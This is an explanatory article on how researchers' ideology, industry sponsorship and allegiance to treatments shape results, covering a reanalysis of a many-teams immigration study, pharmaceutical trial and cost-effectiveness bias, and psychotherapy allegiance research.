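| Average score from peer reviewers, in standard deviations | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The raw averages differ in the direction of the teams' attitudes, but the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is small, at 0.033, or about a quarter of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all estimates. The contrast is sharper among statistically significant results. Negative and significant results made up 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates.

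In the paper's main result, the gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, after Borjas and Breznau controlled for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines. Nearly all of the increase came from the controls for discipline, which gave almost the same estimate when used alone.

It is possible for a control to uncover a gap in this way. Take an invented case in which pro-immigration teams always get estimates 0.08 higher than anti-immigration teams from the same discipline:

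- sociologists: 0.00 for pro-immigration teams and −0.08 for anti-immigration teams
- political scientists: 0.08 for pro-immigration teams and 0.00 for anti-immigration teams

If three-quarters of the pro-immigration teams are sociologists and three-quarters of the anti-immigration teams are political scientists, the overall averages are 0.02 and −0.02. The raw gap is 0.04 because the pro-immigration teams are concentrated in the discipline with lower estimates. Comparing teams within each discipline shows the full gap of 0.08. Statisticians call this suppression. Borjas and Breznau argue that researchers' training may shape both their politics and their methods, so a comparison without controls for discipline would mislead.

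### Five design choices

Borjas and Breznau then asked how attitudes could have reached the estimates. The organizers had recorded 103 decisions that more than one team made. Borjas and Breznau singled out five:

- whether to combine support for different programs, such as health care and housing, into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year have circumstances in common
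- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 different combinations of these choices. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from all the models that used it and called the result the expected estimate. Anti-immigration teams tended to pick combinations with lower expected estimates than pro-immigration teams did. With the same controls, the gap in expected estimates was 0.058, or 68% of the full gap of 0.085. With a different measure of the teams' attitudes, the share was 54%.

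These shares probably overstate the role of the five choices. If only one team used a combination, that combination's expected estimate is the team's own average, which also reflects everything else the team did. The problem is most serious at the extremes, where it matters most. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. Calculating each team's expected estimate from other teams' models alone would be more convincing.

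Participants graded descriptions of one another's models without knowing whose they were or what results they had produced, and they gave the moderate teams' designs the highest marks. Borjas and Breznau take this as evidence that ideology goes with weaker research designs. But they also suggest that reviewers may instead have favored conventional designs, and an unconventional design can be closer to the truth.

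### The four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the result is not robust. They mainly object to how Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams by discipline. Some categories were narrow, such as particular mixes of disciplines within three-person teams, and four of the 71 teams were each the only one in their category.

When a regression has a separate fixed effect for each category, it fits the average of any team alone in its category exactly. That team stays in the dataset but doesn't affect the estimated gap between political camps, because its category has no other team to compare it with. Auspurg and Brüderl say that the four teams in this position account for 80 estimates that contradict the ideology hypothesis. When they changed the categories so that these teams counted, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

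They also object that Borjas and Breznau built the outcome variable and weighted the estimates differently from the original 2022 paper. With the original paper's choices, they found no effect distinguishable from zero. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes the comment at length, reports that they estimated 84 models. The association with ideology was significant in three of them, Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two similar models.

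In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that the comment contains no new evidence warranting a correction. They add that they had already acknowledged their paper's small sample and its reliance on data from an experiment with another purpose.

The disagreement over the word "error" is partly about intent. If Borjas and Breznau meant to use those categories, they made a modeling choice, not a slip. They also did not delete the teams, since their regressions include all 1,253 models. Auspurg and Brüderl wrote in one version of their abstract that the data "were excluded" and in another that they were "effectively excluded", which is more accurate. The result is equally fragile whichever word is right. If it holds only when four of the 71 teams do not influence it, it is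 weak evidence about the teams as a whole.

By contrast, Borjas and Breznau's own robustness check found a significant effect of ideology in 88% of 883 versions of their analysis, using a 10% threshold. Both counts can be correct because they vary different things. The 883 models combine specifications that Borjas and Breznau had already used in their paper and its supplement, while Auspurg and Brüderl changed the discipline categories, the outcome and the weights, which are the choices in dispute. Every model uses the same 71 teams, so neither count amounts to hundreds of independent tests, and the share of significant results depends heavily on which choices the analyst varies.

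Borjas and Breznau also tried other ways of coding discipline and report similar results. One version sorted the 71 teams into 28 combinations of disciplines, which is likely to leave even more teams without a comparison, so it does little to answer the objection. Another used only the lead researcher's discipline, which is a better check. Still, their argument for controlling for discipline shows that the control is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why disciplines should have hidden more than half of the gap.

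In the preprint version of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased themselves, noting that the pair have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust. In one of those checks, *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021), Auspurg and Brüderl reanalyzed an experiment where 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Auspurg and Brüderl concluded that the teams' results differed mainly because the research question was unclear.

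A perfect record of negative verdicts might reflect a bias, or it might mean that Auspurg and Brüderl pick studies that already look doubtful. Either way, the countercharge uses an author effect as a reason to distrust a particular result, and it doesn't change the regression result when the four teams are counted. Anyone can check that result, because the data and code are public.

Among these 71 teams, average estimates differed in line with attitudes to immigration, but the raw gap is small and could be due to chance. The adjusted gap of 0.085 depends too much on one disputed set of controls to serve as a measure of ideological bias. Even if one accepts those controls, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, so the effect might be slight or large. Auspurg and Brüderl have not shown that ideology has no effect, either. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the experiment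 could easily miss a real effect. Some researchers may also have hidden restrictive views because they knew the organizers would see their answers.

Borjas and Breznau are more convincing when they criticize the original analysis for controlling for the teams' design choices, since ideology could affect the estimates through those choices. That is a good reason to reanalyze the data, but the reanalysis has not produced a dependable answer.

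### Which result would please a supporter of immigration?

All of this assumes that people who favor immigration would like to find that it increases support for social programs. Borjas and Breznau treat that finding as favorable to immigration because social scientists often take support for these programs as a sign of social cohesion. A reader disputes the assumption in a comment below the blog post. Some libertarians favor immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state, while many academics on the left hope for the opposite. If the pro-immigration researchers included both groups, their biases would partly cancel out.

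In Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials* (2026), researchers' attitudes to immigration were only weakly correlated (−0.08) with their beliefs about the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social programs. Beforehand, 55% said that it somewhat reduces support, and 37% said that it has no effect. Pro-immigration researchers were hardly more inclined than others to doubt the hypothesis, though they could still have hoped for a result they didn't expect. The teams' prior beliefs also did not significantly predict their estimates.

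Experiments with AI agents have faced the same ambiguity. Miao and colleagues told their pro-immigration agents to favor looser laws, and added that immigration can strengthen solidarity and may even increase support for social programs. The prompts in *Inference after coding agents* (2026) present the user as working with groups that want more open immigration "alongside a strong safety net", or with groups that want less immigration to protect the safety net. In both studies, the researchers had to supply the connection between the political view and the welfare state, whereas the human participants had only answered a question about immigration law.

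*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes 40 runs in which agents repeated the task after being told to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and to favor tougher laws for that reason. Even with this explicit link between belief and policy, their estimates barely changed. When the researchers grouped the human teams by attitude, the teams' estimates differed in the expected direction, but these were the same 71 teams that Borjas and Breznau had studied, so the comparison adds no new evidence about humans.

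Some of the parameters in the study of economists' language have a clearer political direction. Opponents of the minimum wage can use a finding that it destroys many jobs, whatever the economist hoped to find. For a question like the one about immigration and the welfare state, a better experiment would also record, before the researchers see the data, which answer they would prefer.

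## Drug makers' trials and cost-effectiveness models

In medicine, disclosure rules often reveal who has a financial interest in a study. The sponsor also tends to sell a particular product, so readers can tell in advance which result it would prefer. This interest can influence the evidence on a drug twice, when a company pays first for the drug's trials and then for a cost-effectiveness analysis, which uses trial results to estimate whether the drug's health benefits are worth its price.

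Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, drew on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies for its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning randomized trials, still cites the 1.34 figure.

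Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment.

But these comparisons mix different drugs. A company may pay for trials of drugs that work unusually well, or test them against weak alternatives. Sponsored studies would then have better results even if the funder of any given trial didn't affect its outcome.

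### The same drugs under different funders

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against the same alternatives. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

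Three trials are too few to support firm conclusions, so Oostrom pooled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients assigned the same treatment). An arm counted as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer paid for the trial, supplied the data or had ties to an author. A trial of two rival drugs could therefore have one sponsored arm and one unsponsored arm.

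In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its maker, for example, 47% of patients on the drug responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 31% of patients on a placebo. In the other trials, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on a placebo. Paroxetine's advantage was thus 16 percentage points with sponsorship and 2 points without it. The sponsorship effect for this comparison is the difference, 14 points.

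Oostrom's main regression does the same for every pair of drugs, using a fixed effect for each drug within each pair. On average, sponsorship raised a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.27). That is about half the average advantage over the placebo, or over the weakest drug where a pair had no placebo, which was 0.35. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, when the average for all arms was 39%.

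Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors, so some of the older association came from what they chose to study. The 0.17 remains after the regression accounts for both.

If each company's trials lean toward its own drug, the effect should be largest where rival companies fund trials of the same pair. The estimate was higher for such pairs (0.25) than for pairs that included trials without company money (0.16), but the two are too imprecise to tell apart. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports a similar pattern for statins, which lower cholesterol. Among industry-funded trials, the odds of a significant result in favor of the drug under test were 20 times as high when its maker funded the trial. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

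Some of Oostrom's estimate may reflect timing. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average, and a drug that won approval partly through lucky early results would tend to do worse in later trials. Controlling for the time since approval lowered the effect to 0.14. Weighting each arm by its number of patients also gave a smaller effect, 0.10, which suggests that the effect is weaker in large trials. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was 0.09 and not distinguishable from zero.

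### The trials that nobody published

A company could get more favorable results by designing its trials differently. Oostrom mentions a Pfizer-backed trial that found the herbal remedy St. John's wort ineffective against major depression. Pfizer sold a competing antidepressant, Zoloft. Critics replied that the patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters did not expect it to help such patients.

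In the psychiatric trials, the design features that Oostrom could observe explain little of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and their patients were about equally ill at the start. Controlling for these features left the effect at 0.16 standard deviations. Oostrom also used them to predict how well each drug would do in each trial. By these predictions, the design of sponsored trials favored the sponsor's drug by only 0.006 standard deviations, or 4% of the sponsorship effect. However, the confidence interval for that share runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. The data also leave out some features, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

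Selective publication appears to matter much more. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, which earlier reviewers had found through regulators, registries and companies. For sponsored drugs, a result one standard deviation better was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher probability of publication. For other drugs, the difference was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

To estimate how much of the sponsorship effect this explains, Oostrom needed to know how many trials were missing. Of 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, the collection had results for only 23%, or roughly one in four. Oostrom then used the 77 unpublished trials to stand in for the missing ones:

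- Adding each unpublished trial once reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%.
- Assuming that each unpublished trial represented four reduced it by about 50%.
- Assuming that companies and others had run four trials for every one in the whole collection, and that all the missing ones resembled the unpublished trials, reduced it by about 90%.

The last calculation counts each of the 77 unpublished trials 19 times, so it relies heavily on them being typical of the many more Oostrom could not see. It would also exaggerate publication bias if researchers abandoned some registered trials before getting any results. The standard errors are also large. Publication bias is probably the main cause of the effect in these data, but its exact share is unknown.

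A group of medical journals agreed that from July 2005 they would publish new trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial, because outsiders can see that it took place. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 before the change and about 0.07 in trials published after 2005, a statistically significant drop of 0.155.

Registration may not fully explain why the sponsorship effect shrank. Attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, and a 2007 US law required companies to report the results of many trials. Only 12% of the sample was ever registered. Registered trials showed no sponsorship effect on average, compared with 0.19 for the others, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Many drugs in use also predate the new rules. Prozac was approved in 1987 and Zoloft in 1991, so much of the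 evidence for them comes from the period when the effect was larger.

Oostrom calculated that without the sponsorship effect, 70% of the drugs in the sample might have won approval instead of 77%. The estimate assumes that the link between reported efficacy and approval is causal, and that regulators did not already discount sponsored results.

The 0.17 may not apply to other kinds of medicine. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies of how funding relates to results, covering 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. Overall, commercially funded trials reported effects about 5% more favorable, but the confidence interval ran from 15% more favorable to 6% less favorable. In the studies that assessed whether the funder could influence the trial, trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated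 the effect by 12% on average, with an interval from 3% to 21%. Studies that considered only the source of the money found no exaggeration.

The two sets of findings contradict each other less than they seem to. The label "commercially funded" does not show which drug the funder sells. In a trial of two rival drugs, that determines which drug the result would favor, so results that lean in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Oostrom's method separates the two directions. Psychiatric trials also measure success by a clinician's rating of the patient, which leaves more room for judgment than a laboratory test.

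### How a cost-effectiveness model works

A health system that is considering a new drug wants to know how much health it would get for the money. Analysts often measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where each year of life counts according to how healthy the person is. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with a serious illness might count as 0.5. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of each extra QALY:

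ICER = (cost with the new drug − cost with the comparator) / (QALYs with the new drug − QALYs with the comparator)

The comparator is the treatment patients would otherwise get. Payers may compare the cost-effectiveness ratio with a threshold, such as $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and use the ratio when they negotiate the drug's price.

A trial may follow patients for only a year or two, while the disease and the treatment's effects can last for decades. Analysts therefore build a model that divides patients among a few health states and moves some of them from one state to another in each period. Suppose that 1,000 patients begin in a stable state. With the existing treatment, 20% of them get worse in the first year and 10% die, which leaves 700 stable and 200 worse. If a stable year has a health weight of 0.8 and a year in the worse state has a weight of 0.5, the year is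 worth:

700 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.5 = 660 QALYs

With the new drug, 10% get worse and 5% die, so the year is worth:

850 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5 = 730 QALYs

The drug has gained 70 QALYs, or 0.07 per patient. The model repeats this calculation for each year up to its time horizon, the last year it counts. It adds up costs the same way, using a typical cost of care for each health state.

Trial data can supply the rates at which patients move between states in the early years. The sponsor's analysts have to choose much of the rest:

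- which treatment serves as the comparator
- how long the drug keeps working after the trial ends
- which mathematical curve to use to project survival beyond the data
- which source to use for the health weights
- how many years to count
- which costs to include, such as the part of each vial that hospitals throw away

Any one of these assumptions can decide whether a drug passes a cost-effectiveness threshold. Suppose a course of treatment costs $60,000 more than the comparator and gains 0.25 QALYs in each year that it works. If the trial lasted only two years, analysts have to assume how long the benefit lasts. If they assume four years, the drug adds 1.0 QALY at $60,000 per QALY and fails a $50,000 threshold. If they assume six years, it adds 1.5 QALYs at $40,000 per QALY and passes.

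Leaving out unpublished trials can add to the distortion. Suppose published and unpublished trials together would show a gain of 0.20 QALYs a year. Over four years that is 0.8 QALYs, or $75,000 per QALY. Selective publication would then lower the ratio from $75,000 to $60,000, and the longer benefit would lower it again to $40,000.

Real models can be even more sensitive to modeling choices. *Evaluating the Impact of Different Natural History Modeling Methods on Cost-Effectiveness Decisions* compared five ways of modeling how Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, progresses over a patient's life. The treatment's extra cost was between £1.52 million and £1.58 million under all five. The treatment added 0.77 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) under a method that relied on assumptions, but between 0.25 and 0.28 under the other four. The cost per QALY gained therefore ranged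 from £1.96 million to £6.19 million. The comparison shows how much a defensible-looking choice can change the result, but it is not evidence that any sponsor has exploited such a choice.

### Sponsorship and published cost-effectiveness ratios

*Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (2006) examined 494 studies published up to the end of 2001 and found that industry-funded ones were more likely to report ratios below common thresholds. Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, later used a registry of studies published from 1976 to 2021. It yielded 8,192 analyses, of which industry had sponsored 2,437. Both studies adjusted for other traits of the analyses. Their odds ratios for reporting a cost per QALY below each threshold were:

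| Threshold per QALY | *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* | Xie and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.1 | – |
| $50,000 | 3.2 | 2.06 |
| $100,000 | 3.3 | 2.95 |
| $150,000 | – | 3.34 |

The two columns are not independent, because the registry covers the earlier period too. The older study left each ratio in the dollars of the year it was published, while Xie and Zhou converted everything to 2021 dollars.

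In Xie and Zhou's data, 78.1% of sponsored analyses reported a ratio below $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the others, a difference of about 13 percentage points. At $150,000 the difference is about 12 points, but the odds ratio is higher because so few sponsored analyses had unfavorable results at that level. Only 7.3% of sponsored analyses reported a ratio above $150,000 or found the product both more expensive and less effective, compared with 19.2% of the others.

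Xie and Zhou also compared the cost-effectiveness ratios in the 5,877 analyses in which the product cost more and worked better. After adjustment, ratios from sponsored analyses were 33% lower (confidence interval 26% to 40%). A one-third reduction would lower a ratio of $60,000 per QALY to $40,000, as in the invented example.

The difference was statistically significant in analyses that used models, but not in those based on patient data from a single trial. Trial-based analyses count the costs and health outcomes recorded during the trial, so they need fewer assumptions about later years. Xie and Zhou suggest that industry analysts tend to pick model inputs that favor their product, and that trial registration has made trial-based analyses more transparent. This fits Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, since most of the cost-effectiveness analyses are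 also fairly recent.

The trial-based group is much smaller, however. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a commentary on the study, notes that about nine in ten analyses used models, whoever paid for them. That leaves roughly 240 sponsored and 620 other trial-based analyses, and a moderate gap could go undetected in a group that small. But Xie and Zhou split their sample only by traits that had first passed a strict test for a difference in the sponsorship effect, so the contrast between models and trials is less likely to be an accident of sample size. The contrast is good evidence that a model's extra choices matter, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that trial-based analyses are free of sponsorship effects.

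### Company and independent estimates for the same drug

Xie and Zhou's comparison has the same weakness as the older trial reviews, in that the sponsored and independent analyses usually cover different products. A company has little reason to pay for a study that it expects to show poor value. If companies can predict this well, sponsored studies would report lower cost-effectiveness ratios even without any bias. Xie and Zhou also could not check whether sponsors had chosen weak comparators.

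Studies of competing drugs cast some doubt on this explanation. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every company-sponsored analysis it reviewed found the sponsor's statin to be good value against whatever it was compared with, including rival statins. Competing companies cannot all have the better drug in the same comparison, but each can be right if they study different patients or prices. A better test is to have two groups estimate the value of the same drug.

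In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It routinely takes evidence from the manufacturer and has an academic group assess the drug as well. *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness submitted to the National Institute* (Miners, Garau and Fidan, 2005) compared the two sets of estimates from NICE's first 62 appraisals. The manufacturers' cost-effectiveness ratios were significantly lower, according to *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (Chauhan, Miners and Fischer, 2007), a follow-up that looked for reasons for the difference.

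Walton, O'Connor and colleagues (2019), in *A Review of Issues Affecting the Efficiency of Decision Making*, studied 146 later appraisals. The companies' main estimates averaged £31,635 per QALY and the academic reviewers' averaged £51,644. The median increase from the company's estimate to the reviewers' was 32.7%, which puts the company's figure about 25% below the reviewers'. That gap is somewhat smaller than Xie and Zhou's 33%, but companies' skill at choosing good products cannot explain it, because both sides were judging the same drug.

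The averages may understate the difference because they leave out cases in which the reviewers rejected the company's claim that its drug was both cheaper and better. The reviewers also started from the company's work. In the early appraisals, academic groups had time to develop their own analyses. *Inside the ‘Black Box’ of Pharmaceuticalisation* describes how NICE later adopted a faster process that reduced these groups' role to reviewing the manufacturer's data. Reviewers who start from the company's model may keep some of its assumptions.

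The disagreement has practical effects. NICE initially rejected 84 of the 146 treatments, most often because they cost too much for the benefit, and later approved 61 of these. In 38% of the reversals, the main reason was a new or larger discount from the company. Xie and Zhou point out that many poorer countries cannot afford independent reviews and have to rely on published analyses, which weakens their bargaining position.

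*Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) examined 73 uses of cancer drugs reviewed in Canada. Independent panels had rerun the manufacturers' models with different inputs and given a low and a high estimate of the cost-effectiveness ratio for each use. The manufacturers' ratios averaged C$134,241 per quality-adjusted life year, compared with C$166,382 for the panels' low estimates and C$365,018 for their high ones. The manufacturers' ratios were lower than the panels' low estimates in 52 cases and higher in 14.

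The panels largely accepted the manufacturers' figures for extra cost but disputed their estimates of how much health the drugs would add. The most common complaint, in 50 of the 73 cases, was that the model counted too many years, and the panels shortened the period in 49 of those cases. Some models had a group of cancer patients surviving for 30 or 40 years, which the panels found clinically implausible. Panels also objected to the health weights in 36 cases. The optimism was therefore mostly in the parts of the model that trial data constrain least.

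The reviewers may also be wrong. Saluja and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to err consistently in one direction, because the panels consisted of academics independent of both manufacturers and payers, and different people handled different drugs. But people with the same job can share habits. *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* found that Canada's agency criticized the time horizon in 44% of manufacturers' cancer submissions, while NICE did so in only 8%. NICE was much more likely to criticize how a model extended its results beyond the trial. Both criticisms can address the same problem, a model that predicts implausibly long survival, but the difference shows that a reviewer's corrections depend partly on the agency's customs. How long patients who took these drugs actually lived would be a better standard than either side's estimate.

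In Japan, the manufacturer and a public research center agree on the patient groups and the comparator before either completes its analysis, so the choice of comparator cannot account for differences between their results. *Investigation of Differences Between Manufacturers and Public Analyses in Health Technology Assessment* (Hirano, Yuasa and colleagues, 2025) covered 31 drugs and 74 patient groups. The manufacturers' analyses found good value in 71.6% of the groups, compared with 43.2% for the public analyses.

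Hirano and colleagues looked at 17 of the drugs in more detail. The public center most often asked for changes to the drug's assumed effects (11 drugs), then to the health weights (8 drugs). It questioned the weights for two of the seven drugs whose manufacturers had used the questionnaire preferred in the Japanese guidelines, and for seven of the ten whose manufacturers had used something else. Hirano and colleagues see this partly as a reason for the public side to be more flexible, since the standard questionnaire can miss benefits such as a more convenient dosing schedule.

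That reading would suit manufacturers, and Pfizer Japan funded the study. Two of its four authors work for the company, a third works for the consulting firm that Pfizer paid, and the fourth has received consulting fees from Pfizer. The argument about convenience may still be correct. The count of favorable results is harder to attribute to the sponsor, because manufacturers got the more favorable result far more often than the public center did.

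## Researchers who believe in the treatment they test

Author effects also appear where no company pays for the study. Most psychotherapies have no manufacturer, but the researchers who test a therapy have often invented it, taught it for years or built a career on it. Researcher allegiance is a researcher's prior belief in, or personal tie to, the treatment or program they test. Its influence is hard to guard against in psychotherapy trials because therapists can't be blinded to the therapy they deliver.

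### How reviewers code allegiance

Researchers rarely declare an allegiance to a treatment. *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Maddox and Berle, 2024) cites a survey that found signs of allegiance in 793 of 1,198 randomized trials, only 25 of which disclosed it. Reviewers therefore have to infer it by interviewing the researchers, asking colleagues, reading the researchers' earlier publications or looking for signs in the trial report (the reprint method).

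Maddox and Berle applied the reprint method to trials of cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. They scored each treatment in a trial as follows:

- one point if an author developed the treatment or advocates it
- another point if, in addition, the authors supervised its therapists or acted as therapists themselves, or its therapists had extensive training
- one point if its therapists got more training or supervision than those delivering the other treatment
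- one point if its patients got more time face to face with a therapist
- minus one point each for a supervisor who was not a recognized expert, harmful changes to the treatment manual, and rules that kept therapists from responding as any reasonable therapist would

The trial's allegiance score is the score for cognitive processing therapy minus the score for the treatment it was up against.

Most of these items record how the researchers ran the trial, so researchers with no strong beliefs could score high because they provided unequal training. The trial's results can also affect the coding. Leykin and DeRubeis (2009), in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research*, warned that authors often write their papers after seeing the results, so the introduction may show enthusiasm that the trial created. Maddox and Berle describe a 1985 test of this idea that found no significant difference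 between the signs of allegiance in researchers' current and earlier papers.

That is reassuring about the latest trial but not about earlier ones. Maddox and Berle counted one paper as advocating a treatment because it said that an earlier trial had greatly reduced patients' symptoms. Such a statement could reflect bias or accurately summarize the evidence.

### From 69% of the variance to 7%

Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments. They rated researchers' allegiance from the papers, from colleagues who knew the researchers well and from the researchers' own accounts. Each rating correlated with the relative success of the treatments, and together the three explained 69% of the variance in outcomes. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) still cited the figure as the share of variance that allegiance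 explains in psychotherapy research. It applies to differences between treatments in these studies and does not measure how much an individual patient's recovery depends on the researcher.

*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a treatment and its results. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is about 7% here. Explaining 69% would require a correlation of 0.83. If allegiance and results both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.83 means that researchers with above-average allegiance to a treatment would get above-average results for it 81% of the time. With a correlation of 0.26, they would do so 58% of the time, compared with 50% if allegiance and results were unrelated.

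Some of the gap between the two figures may come from measurement, because combining three imperfect ratings of belief cancels some of their errors and raises the correlation. Three ratings can also fit 29 data points partly by chance, but chance alone would explain only about 11% of the variance on average. Hindsight may also have contributed, since the researchers and their colleagues gave their ratings after the studies were finished and may have remembered someone as a believer in whichever therapy won. However, Munder and colleagues found that the strength of the association did not depend on how reviewers had measured allegiance.

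The larger figure also comes from a small set of studies, while the smaller one averages over many literatures, some of which show little or no association. The association can also weaken over time within one literature. In a review of cognitive therapy for depression that Maddox and Berle describe, allegiance predicted half the variation in outcomes among studies from before 1987 but had no strong effect in later ones.

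Munder and colleagues also found a stronger association in meta-analyses by researchers who believed that allegiance biases results. Research on allegiance therefore shows an allegiance effect too, so the average of 0.26 may be somewhat too high.

### Where newer reviews find little

Several recent reviews report that allegiance doesn't predict outcomes, or does so only in some cases. Maddox and Berle found no significant association in the 17 trials that compared cognitive processing therapy with another active treatment. For each extra point of allegiance, the therapy's advantage was 0.07 standard deviations larger, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.19. They concluded there is no evidence that allegiance has unduly influenced this research.

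But the therapy's average advantage in these trials was only 0.25. If the estimate of 0.07 is right, a three-point difference in allegiance would add 0.21, nearly as much as the average advantage. Seventeen trials are too few to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, which emphasize an empathic relationship between therapist and client, with other approaches. Most of the researchers who ran these studies had no allegiance to humanistic therapies. Allegiance was a significant predictor for two of five outcomes, but the team concluded that there was no clear evidence that it had an effect.

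The estimates are more consistent than that count suggests. At follow-up, patients in humanistic therapy had worse symptoms than patients in other therapies by 0.37 standard deviations in studies whose researchers had an allegiance against humanistic therapy, and by 0.16 in the other studies. At the end of treatment, the gaps were 0.32 and 0.13. The difference between the two groups of studies was statistically significant only at follow-up, but it was almost the same size at both points. For all five outcomes, humanistic therapies did relatively better where researchers had no allegiance against them. Many of the same studies contribute to several outcomes, so the five results are not independent, but the pattern looks more like a modest effect than none.

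Whether researchers' allegiance to a treatment affects the results may also depend on the patients. *Is there an allegiance bias on the efficacy of systemic therapy?* (2026) examined systemic therapy, which treats people's problems as part of their relationships, often with the family in the room. Allegiance played a role in studies of children and adolescents, while in studies of adults the risk of bias mattered instead.

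### How belief can change a trial

A researcher can bias a study toward a treatment before there are any data, for example by comparing it with a weak alternative, as drug companies sometimes do. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), also by Munder's group, found that allegiance was more strongly associated with outcomes in studies with weaker methods. Differences in what the paper calls conceptual quality, roughly whether each treatment was a serious therapy with its own rationale, explained part of the association.

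The humanistic trials show how this can happen. Many used humanistic therapy as the control condition for another treatment. Schünemann and colleagues counted a treatment as genuine if it met just two of five criteria, such as trained therapists or an established manual, and only about half of the humanistic treatments did. Whether a treatment met this standard was related to the researchers' allegiance.

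Researchers can also give their preferred therapy better-prepared therapists. In the trials of cognitive processing therapy, most of the allegiance points came from authorship, training and supervision. It is less clear how much this preparation helps patients. According to research that Schünemann and colleagues summarize, a therapist's competence has only a small effect on outcomes (0.14 standard deviations), and following the protocol closely has almost none (0.04). Slightly better training would explain little of the difference in outcomes, although a comparison therapist with hardly any training might do much worse.

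The choice of outcomes can also favor the treatment. A test written by a program's developer can concentrate on exactly what the program teaches, and education studies tend to find larger effects on such tests than on independent ones. Researchers may also measure many outcomes and report only some. *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions*, a review of parenting programs, found a number of studies that reported data from only some of the scales they had used. The reviewers did not know why, but thought it plausible that the missing results were disappointing.

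Finally, researchers who believe in a treatment may be less willing to publish a trial in which it failed. Maddox and Berle mention a project by Yoder and colleagues to test this using grant applications. Researchers write applications before they have results, so the applications would also provide a measure of allegiance that the results could not have influenced. Yoder and colleagues had not published their findings when Maddox and Berle wrote.

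### Developers who evaluate their own programs

Crime prevention researchers have had a similar debate. Trials of prevention programs report considerably larger effects when the program's developer takes part in the study. In *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, Eisner (2009) contrasted two explanations. On the "cynical" view, developers bias the results because they have a financial or ideological stake in success. On the "high fidelity" view, developers make sure that staff deliver the program properly, so the larger effects are real. Eisner concluded that the evidence could not rule out a substantial bias.

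The two views differ on whether the developer's estimate is true, but under either one, most cities that adopt the program should expect a smaller effect. Even if the high fidelity view is correct, the estimate applies to the program under its developer's supervision, which most cities will not have.

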